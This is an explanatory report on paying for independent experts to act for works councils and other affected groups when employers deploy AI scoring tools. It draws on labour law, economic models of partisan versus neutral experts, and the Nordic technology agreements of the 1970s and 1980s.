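# Paying for independent experts on behalf of people affected by AI systems

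## What is funded adversarial expertise, and what problem is it meant to solve?

In funded adversarial expertise, one side of a dispute chooses a technical expert to test the other side's claims. The expert answers to the side that chose them, but someone else pays. Versions of this have existed in labour law, utility regulation and the courts for decades. This report covers its use with deployed artificial intelligence (AI) systems that score, schedule, pay or refuse people. The deployer is the organisation that puts such a system to use, as distinct from the vendor that built it. The affected stakeholders are the people about whom the system makes or supports decisions, and the bodies that represent them. The problem is that these stakeholders seldom know much about the system and can seldom afford an expert who does.

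### An insurer buys a scoring tool

In an invented case, an insurer with 600 employees, 400 full-time and 200 part-time, buys a tool that scores their phone calls with customers. Managers use the scores in yearly appraisals, which affect bonuses and promotion. The employees have a works council, a body they elect that has certain legal rights. Its members handle claims and sell policies, and none has trained in statistics or software. Management has told the council about the tool and wants an answer within weeks.

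Each party holds a different part of the facts:

- The vendor knows how it built the model, which recordings it used for training and which accuracy tests it ran. It knows little about what the insurer's managers will do with a low score.
- The insurer knows the contract, the settings it chose and the purpose of the scores. Once the tool runs, it also holds every score and can compare them by team or by working hours. It has probably never looked inside the model.
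- The council knows the work. Its members can tell which calls run long for good reasons, and they know that part-timers cover most of the evening shift, when the angrier customers ring. About the tool itself they have a slide presentation.

Economists call this an information asymmetry, meaning that one side of a decision knows much more about the facts than the other. The council has knowledge of the job that management lacks, but it knows far less than management about the tool itself.

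Nobody in the story knows whether the tool gives full-timers and part-timers the same score for equally good calls. The insurer could begin to find out from its own data, but it has little reason to look. *A relationship and not a thing* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2022) describes this as a general pattern. Developers hold a near-monopoly on information about how their systems work, and they have an incentive to stay ignorant of some of the effects, because a company can be liable for failing to act on a danger it knew about. An expert for the council would therefore have to produce some of the facts instead of just asking for them.

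AI developers also seldom consult the people their systems affect. In a survey of developers reported in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025), 32% said their system affected people who do not use it, and 11% had involved such people in their work.

### Information, consultation and consent

Freeman and Lazear (1995) write in *An Economic Analysis of Works Councils* that most Western European countries require works councils in firms above a certain size. Unlike a union, a council as they define it cannot call a strike or negotiate wages. In Germany, the *Works Constitution Act* (2001) lets employees elect a council in any establishment with at least five permanent staff who can vote. For an establishment of the insurer's size, the council has 11 members. Only 7% of German establishments, mostly large ones, have a council, according to a study by an employer-friendly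 institute cited in *Mitbestimmung im Betrieb*, a September 2026 news-agency report in the Ostfriesen-Zeitung. Councils represent about one in three private-sector employees, down from one in two in 1996.

A council's power depends on the kind of right it has, and the weakest is a right to information. The European Union's *Directive 2002/14/EC* (2002) defines information as data that the employer gives the representatives so that they can learn about a subject and examine it. The data must come early enough, and in a suitable form, for them to make "an adequate study".

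Consultation goes further, and the directive defines it as an exchange of views and a dialogue in which the representatives give an opinion, meet the employer, and receive a response with reasons. On decisions likely to change the organisation of work substantially, the two sides must talk with a view to agreement, but the employer may still go ahead if they fail to agree. The directive also places a duty of confidentiality on "any experts who assist" the representatives, but it gives the representatives no right to an expert and does not specify who would pay for one.

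When the works council's consent is required, the employer cannot act alone. German law calls this co-determination, and the *German Works Council Constitution Act*, a guide for investors from the Business Location Center, lists monitoring software among the subjects that need it. Austria requires the council's consent to monitoring systems that affect human dignity, according to *Austria* (2023), an entry in a legal database run by Eurofound, the EU's agency for working conditions. If a German employer and its council cannot agree, the question goes to a conciliation committee. Each side appoints the same number of members, and an independent chair votes only if the others tie.

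Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026), a law firm's checklist for employers, sorts the German rights along these lines and says an AI-based performance management system will probably trigger rights of every kind. A German insurer would need its works council's agreement to introduce a tool that can monitor staff, and separate agreement on the principles it uses to appraise them. If the insurer bypassed the council, the council could ask a labour court to stop the roll-out. An expert's finding therefore carries much more weight when the insurer needs the council's consent, because the insurer must then satisfy the council or persuade the chair of the committee. If the council only has a right to be consulted, the insurer must answer the finding but may then ignore it.

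### Why information alone is worth little

Freeman and Lazear built a small model of what information is worth to a workforce. It also shows what goes wrong when workers cannot understand the information they receive. Workers choose between a normal pace and a fast one. A job at the normal pace is worth N to them, a job at the fast pace is worth F, and losing the job is worth L, with N above F and F above L. With probability p, the firm is doing well and will survive at either pace. Otherwise, it closes unless they work fast. Managers know which state the firm is in, but workers discount what managers tell them because managers would like the fast pace in good times too.

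Workers who cannot tell whether the firm is doing well or badly have to pick one pace and stick to it. Normal pace is worth pN + (1 − p)L on average and fast pace is worth F, so normal pace is better when p, the chance that the firm is doing well, exceeds (F − L)/(N − L). Suppose N is 10, F is 6 and L is 2, which makes the threshold 0.5, and the firm does well 80% of the time. The workers insist on normal pace and get 8.4 on average. If they could see the firm's true state, they would work fast only in bad times and get 9.2 on average. The firm would gain too, because it would no longer close in bad times.

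If the firm instead does well only 30% of the time, uninformed workers always work fast and get 6, while informed workers would get 7.2. This time the gain comes out of the firm's profits. Since the firm bears that loss and does not receive the workers' share of any gain, it opens its books less often than would be best for both sides together. Freeman and Lazear conclude that a legal duty to disclose has social value where firms would not disclose voluntarily. A footnote adds that the gain must exceed the real costs, which include auditing the books and "training workers to read the books".

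That footnote matters because the whole gain in the model comes from workers who match their response to the facts. A workforce that receives the accounts but cannot tell a good year from a bad one is back at 8.4. The insurer's council is in the same position if it cannot tell a sound scoring tool from a faulty one. It can accept every tool or fight every tool, and either policy will sometimes be wrong. Freeman and Lazear suggest that machinists might do well to elect an accountant as their representative, and they see a case for training councillors. Hiring an expert for councillors extends the same idea.

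An AI system is probably harder to understand than a set of accounts. In *An Algorithmic Equity Toolkit for Technology Audits by Community Advocates and Activists*, Katell, Dailey and colleagues (2019) note that even good documentation of what a system does leaves its unequal effects hard to see. They cite earlier research on Seattle, which in 2017 passed one of the first and strongest American ordinances on government surveillance technology. The city employees who carried it out did not consider any of the technologies on their list algorithmic, although several, including face recognition, used machine learning. These employees had access to the systems and a legal duty to report on them. According to Metcalf and colleagues, a rejected job applicant who wants to prove that a hiring tool is flawed would need an inspection of the model, its training data, its accuracy figures and the basis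 on which it draws inferences about people.

### Four questions that define the mechanism

Many kinds of reviews of AI systems are called "independent," and the word is too broad to be useful. They differ in who chooses the expert, who pays, whom the expert serves, and what the expert may see and do.

| Arrangement | Who chooses? | Who pays? | Whom does it serve? | What may the expert see and do? |
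|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funded adversarial expert | The affected side | The deployer, the state or a fund | The affected side | Test the deployer's claims, with whatever access law or agreement gives |
| Auditor hired by the deployer | The deployer | The deployer | The deployer | Whatever the contract allows |
| Regulator's inspector | The regulator | Usually the public | The regulator | Use legal powers to check compliance |
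| Neutral expert | A court, a regulator or both sides jointly | The parties or the state | Whoever must decide | Answer the questions in the appointment |
| Volunteer critic | Nobody | The critic, or an employer or donor | The critic's own view of the public interest | Study public material and whatever the deployer shares |
| Training for representatives | The representatives | The employer, a union or the state | The representatives | See only what the representatives may see |

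The source of an expert's funding does not settle whose interests the expert serves. *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024) classifies audits by the auditor's tie to the developer. In-house staff carry out first-party audits. Contractors carry out second-party audits, which risk "audit washing", where the auditor caters to the client's interests. Third-party audits come from outsiders who have no contract with the developer, such as regulators, journalists, campaign groups or the affected communities. An expert whom the insurer pays and the council picks does not fit well into any of these categories. The organisation under examination pays the expert, as it does many commercial auditors, but the expert is chosen by and loyal to the other side.

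*Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) proposes that funders of AI projects include independent evaluation in the deployment budget and secure publication by contract before there are any findings to suppress. This would settle who pays, but it would be funded adversarial expertise only if the affected communities also chose the evaluator.

A regulator's inspector has stronger powers than a council's expert is likely to get, but a narrower task. Hartmann and colleagues describe regulatory inspection as a test of whether a system complies with a specification, a standard or a regulation. The insurer's tool could pass that test and still be a poor way to judge someone who works evenings. A neutral expert can consider that wider question, but only as the court, the regulator or the two sides have framed it, and has no duty to argue the council's case. Volunteer critics can raise any issue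 they like, but according to Hartmann and colleagues, researchers and civil society depend on the access companies grant voluntarily, which is sometimes only to documentation. A funded expert with no right to see the data would be in much the same position.

Training is the closest substitute, and it is cheap. KI-Campus' *KI & Mitbestimmung*, a German online course for works councils and staff councils, teaches members to understand AI, know their rights and draft their own agreement. Katell and colleagues designed a toolkit with civil rights and community groups in an American city, after the civil rights organisation told them it needed technical experts to support it. The toolkit has a flowchart for recognising an algorithmic system, a list of questions to ask about it and a demonstration of how face recognition goes wrong. The data scientists who advised them wanted exact descriptions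 of the methods, but the community organisers found such language overwhelming. A trained council can ask the insurer better questions and understand more of the answers, but it still cannot rerun the vendor's accuracy tests.

### What would count as better scrutiny?

"Better scrutiny" can mean that someone finds more faults, that the deployer changes its decisions, or that the people affected end up better off. People often cite evidence for one of these as if it also showed the others.

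Suppose the council gets its expert, who reports that the tool scores part-timers six points lower than full-timers on calls that human listeners rate as equally good. If the gap is real, the expert has found a fault. But an expert who runs twenty separate comparisons on a fair tool, at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, should expect about one false alarm, so a count of reported faults proves little by itself. If the insurer then takes the scores out of its bonus formula, it has changed a decision, but whether the part-timers gain depends on what replaces the scores. Managers who fall back on their own impressions may be harder on part-timers than the tool was.

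The links can break at other points. An insurer might drop the tool because the talks took too long, even though nobody had found anything wrong with it. Or someone may find a fault, but nothing changes as a result. Metcalf and colleagues describe an inquiry by German journalists into a hiring system that scored video interviews for traits such as conscientiousness. Adding a bookcase to the background or changing the picture's tint shifted the scores significantly. Metcalf and colleagues point out that even audits like this cannot create accountability on their own, and that applicants screened out by an algorithm might not know it.

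The three also need different evidence. Judging fault-finding requires knowing which faults existed. Agreements, contracts and court files record changed decisions, but they don't show what the deployer would have done without the expert. Measuring outcomes requires data on pay, appraisals or refusals over time, and a comparison with similar people who had no expert.

### Hopes and worries

The main hope is that an expert on the affected side will ask what neither deployer nor vendor has a reason to ask, and that a council with such an expert can bargain over facts instead of suspicions. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) argues that worker representatives and affected communities should have enough information to test whether safeguards work in practice. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) calls for funding for independent capacity, including for labour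 groups, and for influence over AI governance "rather than only occasional consultation". Employers worry most about delay. Nearly every manager in the interviews Freeman and Lazear drew on named it as a major drawback of consultation, and in September 2026 the German employers' federation demanded the right to decide provisionally without the council in urgent cases. Other worries are trade secrets, cost, experts who find what their client hopes for, clients who cannot tell a good expert from a bad one, and capture, in which a representative or expert slowly drifts towards the interests of the party they should check. Some people also have no council or association to appoint anybody. The underlying question, the role of co-determination, remains unsettled between employers and unions in Germany. *DGB und BDA einigen sich bei KI-Papier nicht auf Mitbestimmung* (2026) reports that in December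 2026 they agreed on a joint position on the opportunities of AI for the economy, but not on co-determination.

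## Why might two partisan experts find more than one neutral expert?

Economists have made a case for partisan experts, mostly for courts and ministries, although the insurer and its works council could share one neutral expert, who would cost a single fee and have no client to please. Their case is partly about getting people to disclose what they already know and partly about getting them to look for things nobody knows yet. The argument for a second expert is stronger when something still has to be discovered.

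### When suspicion is enough

Suppose the insurer has measured how many points the scoring tool takes off part-timers for equally good calls, and the figure is between 0 and 10. The insurer can withhold the figure but can't fake it. The council then needs no expert if it treats silence as proof of a 10-point gap. An insurer with any smaller gap does better to publish, so the council learns the true figure whether or not the insurer publishes.

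*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) works out when a decision-maker can rely on such parties for information. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) summarises how the answer depends on the decision-maker's sophistication. A sophisticated decision-maker understands what the informed party wants and draws conclusions from what it withholds, so one informed party can be enough. An unsophisticated decision-maker learns only what somebody shows them.

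Suspicion of silence works less well if the council does not know whether the insurer has the figure. Say the council thinks the tool is as likely to be biased as fair, and puts the chance that the insurer has tested it at 60%. An insurer that tested the tool and found it fair will publish the result. The insurer therefore stays silent in the 30% of cases where it found bias and the 40% where it never tested. Half of the untested tools are also biased, so after silence the council should put the chance of bias at (30 + 20)/70, or 71%. An insurer that has found bias would rather leave the council at 71% than make it certain, so it keeps quiet. Xu and Suen (2012) build a model around this option of feigning ignorance in *Investment in Concealable Information*. A council that has never heard of such a test is even worse off, because it will not notice that anything is missing.

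In Milgrom and Roberts's analysis, even an unsophisticated decision-maker is more likely to hear the facts if several parties with conflicting aims can supply them, since what hurts one party usually helps another. But Xu and Suen point out that many such arguments assume the rivals have the same information. The insurer's council has a slide presentation, and an expert who sees only the slides cannot reveal what the insurer hides.

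### Paying people to look

Often a figure is missing because nobody has run the test, not because someone is hiding it. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) ask how a decision-maker can get people to look for evidence. As Beniers and colleagues restate it, their model has two opposed causes and three possible decisions. In the insurer's case, the decision-maker could be the chair of the conciliation committee, who can let the scores count towards bonuses, make the insurer drop the tool, or extend a trial in which the scores do not affect pay. The chair should allow the tool's use if all the evidence presented supports it, and have it dropped if all the evidence is against it. If the chair sees both kinds of evidence or neither, the trial should continue.

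Searching for either kind of evidence costs the searcher K and succeeds with probability x, which accounts for the chance that none exists. The chair cannot verify how hard anyone searched, and a contract cannot specify what good evidence would look like. Pay can therefore depend only on the decision, and it cannot be negative.

Each cause has its own expert, who earns w if the decision goes that expert's way. An expert who does not search never wins, and one who searches wins if the search succeeds and the opponent's fails, which has probability x(1 − x). The lowest fee that makes searching worthwhile is therefore w = K/(x(1 − x)). At that fee, each expert receives K on average and earns no surplus.

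Suppose a single expert searches both sides and earns w whenever the chair decides either to use the tool or to drop it. Two searches win the fee with probability 2x(1 − x) and cost 2K. One search wins it with probability x and costs K. The expert will search both sides only if 2x(1 − x)w − 2K is at least xw − K, which requires w to be at least K/(x(1 − 2x)). That fee grows without limit as x approaches 1/2. When x is 1/2 or more, no fee is high enough, because a second search is at least as likely to cancel the first find and lose the fee as to win it. Paying the expert for a continued trial as well would not help, because an expert who did no searching would collect that money every time.

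If K = 1 and x = 0.3, each advocate needs a fee of 4.76 and wins it 21% of the time, so the two together cost 2 on average. The single expert needs a fee of 8.33 and wins it 42% of the time, so that expert costs 3.5 on average and keeps a surplus of 1.5. If the chair offered the single expert only 4.76, the expert would search just one side, because that would bring an average profit of 0.43, while searching both would only break even.

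An hourly fee is not a prize of this kind, so the incentive has to come from somewhere else. Tirole (1993), in *The Internal Organization of Government*, argues that officials whose pay barely varies with results work for their careers, which depend on being seen to pursue some mission. A mission that balances several goals may not serve an official's own interest. Something similar could be true of experts. One who works for councils can build a reputation by finding what councils need, whereas a neutral expert who reports good evidence on both sides may look much like one who found nothing.

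In a University of Cologne dissertation, Kusterer describes a laboratory test of the incentive problem with 474 people. Some played merchants who set wages, and others sales agents who could promote two products. In some treatments, promoting one product hurt sales of the other. Single agents responsible for both rival products promoted both significantly less often than agents in the other treatments, as the theory predicts. But more of them promoted both than the theory predicts, mostly when the merchant's offer was very generous, and merchants earned slightly more on average with one agent than with two. Selling differs from searching for evidence, but the result suggests that fair treatment can partly offset a neutral expert's conflicting incentives.

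### If only the deployer's side can search

The table compares the chair's decision after two searches with the decision if only the insurer's expert searches. In both cases x is still 0.3, and the chair is assumed to act on whatever evidence arrives.

| What two searches would find | Probability | Decision after both searches | Decision if only the insurer searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence for the tool only | 21% | Scores count towards bonuses | Scores count towards bonuses |
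| Evidence against the tool only | 21% | Insurer drops the tool | Trial continues |
| Evidence on both sides | 9% | Trial continues | Scores count towards bonuses |
| Nothing | 49% | Trial continues | Trial continues |

Without the council's search, three decisions in ten come out differently. In 21% of cases the trial continues although a search would have shown that the tool should be dropped, and in 9% the scores start to affect bonuses although the evidence was mixed. The chair has no way to notice these errors. Scores reach the bonus formula in 30% of cases, always with real evidence behind them, and nothing distinguishes the cases in which the council could have found an equally good objection. Leaving out the search saves the cost of one search on average, so the search is worth paying for if a wrong decision does damage of more than about 3.3 times that cost.

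It also matters whether the experts search at the same time or in turn. If both start together and the insurer's expert finds something early, the best result the council's expert can still achieve is a longer trial. An expert who gains only from outright victory will then stop searching. Beniers and colleagues show that the decision-maker therefore has to reward a longer trial as well, which overpays experts who did nothing. Letting the insurer's expert search first avoids this, because the decision-maker can then reward the council's expert for a longer trial if the insurer has made its case, or for withdrawal if it has not. However, searching in turn makes the decision slower or, under a fixed deadline, reduces the amount of searching.

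### Could a neutral investigator do as well?

*Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin, 1998) compares an arbitrator who listens to two opposed parties with one who investigates alone. Shin finds that the partisan procedure is strictly better, even if the lone investigator is on average as well informed as the parties, because an arbitrator who hears both parties can place the burden of proof on the one more likely to have the facts.

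In a simple example of this effect, a tool is equally likely to be biased or fair. The insurer can prove the truth 90% of the time, and the council's expert can prove it 10% of the time. A neutral investigator can prove it 50% of the time, the average of the two, and otherwise guesses.

| Procedure | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|
| Neutral investigator | 25% |
| Both parties heard, tool rejected unless the insurer proves it fair | 5% |
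| Both parties heard, tool accepted unless the council proves it biased | 45% |

If the insurer has the burden of proof, the only errors are rulings against fair tools that it happens to lack proof for. An expert for the council then adds nothing, since the insurer loses whenever it fails to produce proof. If the council has the burden, its expert matters a great deal, and raising the expert's success rate from 10% to 50% cuts errors from 45% to 25%. Shifting the burden may therefore be a cheap substitute for paying an expert, at least where everyone knows that the deployer has the facts. An earlier version of Shin's paper, *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (1997), adds that improving an interested party's information brings increasing returns, while improving the arbitrator's own does not. If that holds for AI systems, a small budget for the council's expert could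 buy very little.

Two limitations make Shin's result less decisive. Xu and Suen note that part of the advantage comes from having two sources of evidence instead of one, rather than from partisanship itself. Shin also takes each party's information as given. When the parties choose how hard to search, Xu and Suen find that two biased sources can leave the decision-maker worse off than one, because each has less influence on the outcome and so less reason to search. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, compare the parties' superior knowledge with the neutrality of an idealised investigator. In their model, the investigator averages all the evidence, while a partisan contest depends on the most favourable item each side can produce, and neither method is always better.

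### Waste, silence and unequal budgets

The economist Gordon Tullock considered partisan contests wasteful. Club Troppo's *Common law versus civil law* (2008) quotes his hypothetical American court case, in which each side supplies 45% of the resources and the government 10%. One side is in the wrong, so 45% of the resources go into misleading the court.

That arithmetic fits a trial in which one party knows it is guilty. If nobody yet knows whether a scoring tool is fair, neither side's tests can be called wasteful in advance. In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, a neutral expert must also search twice, once for each cause, so splitting the work between two experts does not duplicate it. Tullock's complaint still holds when two experts run the same test, or when either side spends money explaining away a sound finding.

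A harder objection to dismiss is that a council's expert who finds that the tool is fair may say nothing. Beniers and colleagues argue that advocates look only for evidence they want to use, so they have nothing to hide, and the other side has its own reason to find the rest. But this assumes that evidence for and against a tool comes from separate searches. A comparison of part-timers' and full-timers' scores is a single test whose result could help either side, and whoever runs it can withhold the result. If the council's expert does so, the harm is small as long as the insurer can run the same comparison on the same data, as it usually can. The harm is larger when the insurer withholds a result and the council has no access to the data.

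Requiring experts to disclose everything is the natural remedy, but Xu and Suen argue that it may weaken the reason to search. Suppose the chair thinks the tool is 50% likely to be biased, and a test would move that figure to 80% or 20% with equal chances. The average is still 50%, so a council that gains in proportion to the chair's suspicion expects no benefit from the test and will not pay for it. The argument is much weaker if the chair will approve the tool unless evidence of bias turns up. The council then loses only the price of the test if the result is clean, and a bad result may change the decision.

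Unequal budgets distort the result most. Suppose the tool marks part-timers down by six points, and a typical test misses the true figure by about two points either way. Each side submits its most favourable result and the chair splits the difference. If each side runs ten tests, the insurer's submission will average about 2.9 points and the council's about 9.1, and their midpoint is the correct six. If the council can afford only two tests, its best result averages about 7.1 and the midpoint falls to 5.

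A weaker side may also give up entirely. *Searching for evidence* (Gössl, Kusterer and Wambach, 2019) models a firm and a regulator who can search for evidence on three topics. The firm gains far more from winning, and the regulator may not search at all, but limiting the case to two topics can get it to search. By the formulas in Kusterer's dissertation, if each possible piece of evidence has a 40% chance of existing, losses from wrong decisions are about a sixth lower when a judge hears both sides fully on two topics than when the judge hears only the firm on three. A council that can pay for only one expert might therefore do better to agree with the insurer to contest only a few questions than to contest everything.

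Demougin and Deffains, in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, find that a partisan procedure always delivers a given level of justice at lower social cost. They still think neutral inquiry may be better, because the parties' wealth limits what they can investigate and the state can control spending on the investigation only by conducting it. Funding the poorer side would meet much of this objection, although the richer side may then change how much it investigates. In a model by Brocas, Carrillo and Palfrey, in *Information Gatekeepers*, when one party's costs of gathering evidence rise, it collects less and its adversary collects more. Laboratory subjects behaved much as the model predicts. By the same logic, an insurer might do less testing of its own once the council has an expert.

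### Who can judge between the experts?

The case for advocates depends on a decision-maker who can recognise good evidence. Tirole explicitly sets this problem aside and assumes that the information will somehow lead to the right decision. A committee chair trained in law may be unable to judge between two statisticians arguing over which phone calls are comparable. The chair may choose a position midway between them, which rewards exaggeration, or trust the better speaker. If hired experts favour their clients, the task is harder still. Gössl and colleagues cite research showing that antitrust decisions by judges without basic training in economics were more likely to be appealed.

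The best argument for a neutral expert seems to be that the chair needs help judging what the partisan experts find, but the neutral expert does not have to work alone. Checking two rival reports for errors is a narrower job than thinking of every test that either side might want. If the neutral expert only does the checking, the partisans still have their incentive to search.

### A third party against capture

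Works councillors and many regulators see the same managers every month for years. *Tripartism* (1991, online edition 2018), by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, argues that repeated contact and discretion help a regulator and a firm to cooperate, with the firm complying willingly and the regulator going easy on honest mistakes. But the same conditions encourage capture and corruption. Rotating inspectors, limiting their discretion or giving one agency several industries to watch makes both capture and cooperation harder.

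Ayres and Braithwaite propose adding a public interest group as a third player alongside the regulator and the firm. The group would see the information the regulator sees, take part in negotiations and have the power to act against the firm if the regulator did not. A regulator tempted to overlook a breach would know that the group could see the same evidence. Ayres and Braithwaite do not want to eliminate every form of capture, since some leniency can benefit both the firm and the public.

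The firm can also capture the group, with money or just friendly attention. If the group is overzealous, the firm has no reason to cooperate, because it expects punishment whatever it does. Ayres and Braithwaite propose keeping the role open to competition, so that a rival group can replace one that has become too lenient. *Self-interest and responsive regulation*, a critique of their proposals, argues that they underrate the many subtle ways interest groups exert influence, and that their recommendations would probably not make regulation more responsive to the general welfare.

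In the insurer's case, the council's expert could play part of the third party's role. Councillors who have grown close to management will find it awkward to approve a tool if their own expert has listed its faults in writing. But the council picks the expert, and a captured council can pick a lenient one. Employees would then have to rely on the next council election, or on a union that could commission its own report.

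### What a real scheme would need

The arguments for a funded partisan expert apply only under fairly demanding conditions:

- **Access.** The expert must be able to run tests on the deployer's data, or at least establish which tests the deployer has run. Otherwise the deployer can go on feigning ignorance.
- **A decision that is still open.** The expert needs a finding to be able to change something, including a finding that wins only a longer trial or a partial restriction. If the insurer has already signed a five-year contract, an expert has little to search for.
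- **Time to reply.** The deployer should present its case first, and the expert should have time to answer it before the decision.
- **Comparable effort.** The two budgets need not match, but the smaller one must pay for serious work on the questions in dispute. If it cannot, the parties should narrow the questions.
- **A known burden of proof.** Everyone should know in advance what happens to the tool if neither side proves anything.
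- **A competent judge.** Whoever decides must be able to tell a sound test from a bad one, or have neutral help in doing so.
- **A way to replace the expert.** The affected people need some means of removing an expert, or a representative, who has drifted towards the deployer or who fights every system regardless of the evidence.

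## What did the workplace technology agreements of the 1970s and 1980s achieve?

Around 1970, when computers began to plan and control factory work, Norwegian unions had much the same problem as the insurer's works council. Unions in Norway, Sweden and Britain responded with technology agreements, which are collective agreements on how an employer introduces new technology and what employees may learn and decide about it. Some gave workers system documents, trained representatives or an outside expert at the employer's expense.

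### A Norwegian union gets its own researchers

In the late 1960s, Norwegian engineering firms were bringing in machine tools that followed coded instructions. Union branches asked their national body, the Iron and Metal Workers' Union, what this would mean for them, but the national officials were just as uncertain. *The Development of Computer Policies in Government, Political Parties, and Trade Unions* (Elgsaas and Hegna, 2009) describes the project that followed. It is partly a participant's account, because Elgsaas sat on the project's steering committee.

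Kristen Nygaard, the research director of the Norwegian Computing Center, had lectured at the union movement's school since 1967. He had helped design the programming language Simula and did not want such tools to serve only owners and employers. In 1970 the union's congress resolved that if management would not cooperate, the union must carry out its own studies and demand that management consider its proposals. The union then asked a public research council for money, the first union to do so for a project of this kind. According to a preparatory note, the aim was for the union to know at least as much about the subject as employers did.

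The engineering employers' association objected to the union's choice of researchers because it considered the Computing Center's staff radical. It tried to move the project to the technical university in Trondheim, where it felt more comfortable, and it had an advantage because the committee handling the application met on its premises. The union's leaders refused, and work started at the Computing Center in January 1971. Nygaard and Bergo (1975), in *The Trade Unions*, call it the first major research project that a Norwegian union had conducted without employers taking part.

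Under the first plan, the researchers studied planning and control systems for engineering firms and wrote several papers, but the branch representatives could not see how to use them. Nygaard feared that the reports would sit unread on the shop stewards' shelves. In the autumn of 1971 the steering committee therefore redefined a result as an action by the union, nationally or in a branch, that gave members more influence over computing at work, which meant that a report was useful only if it led to such an action.

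The researchers wrote a textbook for union members, and from summer 1972 branches at four firms used it to investigate their own workplaces, with help from outside experts and company staff. The branch at Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk evaluated a new control system, and the one at NEBB, an electrical manufacturer, examined the firm's organisation, control systems and working conditions. The branch at the Øglænd bicycle factory assessed the planning of a new production building, and the one at Hydraulikk wrote a programme of action on company policy. About 120 people had helped produce eight reports by the time the project ended in spring 1973.

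Elgsaas and Hegna list the subjects of these studies, but not the faults the branches found or the changes the firms made. The effect on bargaining is easier to trace. In 1974 the tyre maker Viking-Askim wanted to control its production with a new data system, and the local union asked Nygaard to help it negotiate. The resulting agreement, which Elgsaas and Hegna call the world's first data agreement, gave employees a right to information and a part in the design, introduction and use of data systems. Less than a year later, the national confederations of unions (LO) and employers (N.A.F.) signed a framework agreement along the same lines, and the government and the public-sector unions made a similar one. The Working Environment Act of 1977 then gave employees in every Norwegian enterprise the right to be informed about planning and control systems, to be trained in them and to take part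 in designing them.

Elgsaas and Hegna consider the national agreement and the Act direct results of the research project. But they also describe close ties between LO and the Labour Party, which was in government. The member of parliament who led work on the bill had once been a local leader of the iron and metal workers. The unions probably learned from the project what to ask for, then used their political strength to make it a national rule.

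### What a data shop steward could demand

A shop steward is a union representative members elect at their workplace. The framework agreement let employees choose a special steward for computer systems, usually called a data shop steward. LO and N.A.F.'s *Basic Agreement of 1978* (1978), the master agreement between the two confederations, allowed these stewards in addition to the ordinary number. If it had covered the insurer with 600 employees, the staff could have elected up to ten ordinary stewards and a data steward.

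The 1978 version of the framework gave the data steward time, training and documents, but no outside expert. LO and N.A.F. (1982) added an outside expert when they revised the framework.

| What the employees' side could demand | On what terms? | Who paid? |
|---|---|---|
| Information about planned systems | Before the firm put its decisions into effect, in language a non-specialist could follow | The firm, including lost earnings |
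| A data steward | More than one only if the firm agreed | The firm, which had to allow the necessary time |
| Training for the data steward | Enough to do the job properly | The firm |
| Documents | Everything on the equipment and programs that the agreement covered | The firm held them already |
| The firm's own specialists (from 1982) | To a reasonable extent, in consultation with management | The firm |
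| An outside expert (from 1982) | If necessary, with management's agreement and through LO | The firm, unless the two sides had agreed otherwise beforehand |

The last row comes close to funded adversarial expertise, since the expert would advise the employees and the firm would normally pay. But the firm also had to agree to the consultation, as the official English text of 1990 makes clear with the words "by agreement with the management". An employer that expected an unwelcome report could delay the consultation or press for a more sympathetic expert. The engineering employers had no such power over the metalworkers' project, which they tried and failed to move to Trondheim.

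The 1982 agreement also required a firm to define clearly what it would use a data system for, and to discuss any other use with the stewards first. If the insurer had bought its scoring tool to help train new staff, it would have had to talk to the stewards before using the scores for bonuses.

Data stewards could read how a computer system worked, but they had no stated right to test it. Work-study stewards, who were covered by the same set of agreements, could have measurements checked. Norwegian firms timed jobs to set piece rates, which pay workers by output. The employees elected a work-study steward as their own expert on these timings, and the firm paid for the training. If a worker rejected a proposed rate, the steward and the firm's specialist went through the measurements together and, if necessary, timed the job again. The framework agreement contained no such procedure for computers.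 For the insurer's tool, the equivalent of a second timing would be having people listen to a sample of calls and score them again.

The framework also did not require the union's consent to a system. If the two sides at a firm could not agree on a local version of the framework, either could refer the matter to the national confederations. The Basic Agreement ruled out strikes while a collective agreement was in force and sent disputes over its meaning to the Labour Court, where only LO and N.A.F. could sue. A steward who found a serious fault could argue, appeal to the national level and embarrass the firm, but could not stop the system alone.

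### Swedish consultants and the move into design

Sweden's Co-determination Act of 1976 required employers to negotiate with the union before deciding on major changes. Later agreements, notably the Development Agreement of 1982 between the main private-sector employers' and union organisations, added employee consultants, specialists who worked for the local union at the employer's expense. Their reports could strengthen the union's case in the negotiations that the Act required, but the employer could still go ahead if the talks failed.

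Researchers also worked directly for Swedish unions. In the DEMOS project (short for the Swedish for "democratic control and planning"), which ran from 1975 to 1980 on the Norwegian model, they helped unions study the technology employers were introducing and decide what to demand in negotiations. An essay by Bauhaus Dessau traces the methods of cooperative design to the period when Nordic labour law and union activism brought computer scientists into projects on workplace democracy.

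Its successor, UTOPIA, took a different approach. UTOPIA's 1980 research programme drew on the experience of the 1970s and argued that existing technology limited how far anyone could redesign the work around it. A union could identify the faults in an employer's system and still have no better system to choose. From 1981 to 1985, the researchers and the Nordic graphic workers' unions therefore tried to design computer tools for newspaper production that would preserve printers' skills and the quality of the product. At various stages they worked with Liber, a state-owned Swedish publisher and computer supplier that was developing a system for text and images, and with two newspapers, Aftonbladet in Sweden and Information in Denmark.

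Pelle Ehn, who worked on both DEMOS and UTOPIA, argues in *Scandinavian Design* that democratic participation and better skills are aims of design in their own right, alongside productivity and product quality. In *Co-operative Design*, written about twenty years after UTOPIA, Ehn and other participants in the project attribute its lasting influence mostly to its working methods, such as early design sessions with users and rough, low-tech models that people could try before a finished system existed. They describe these methods as a "secondary result" that became common practice in computer system design.

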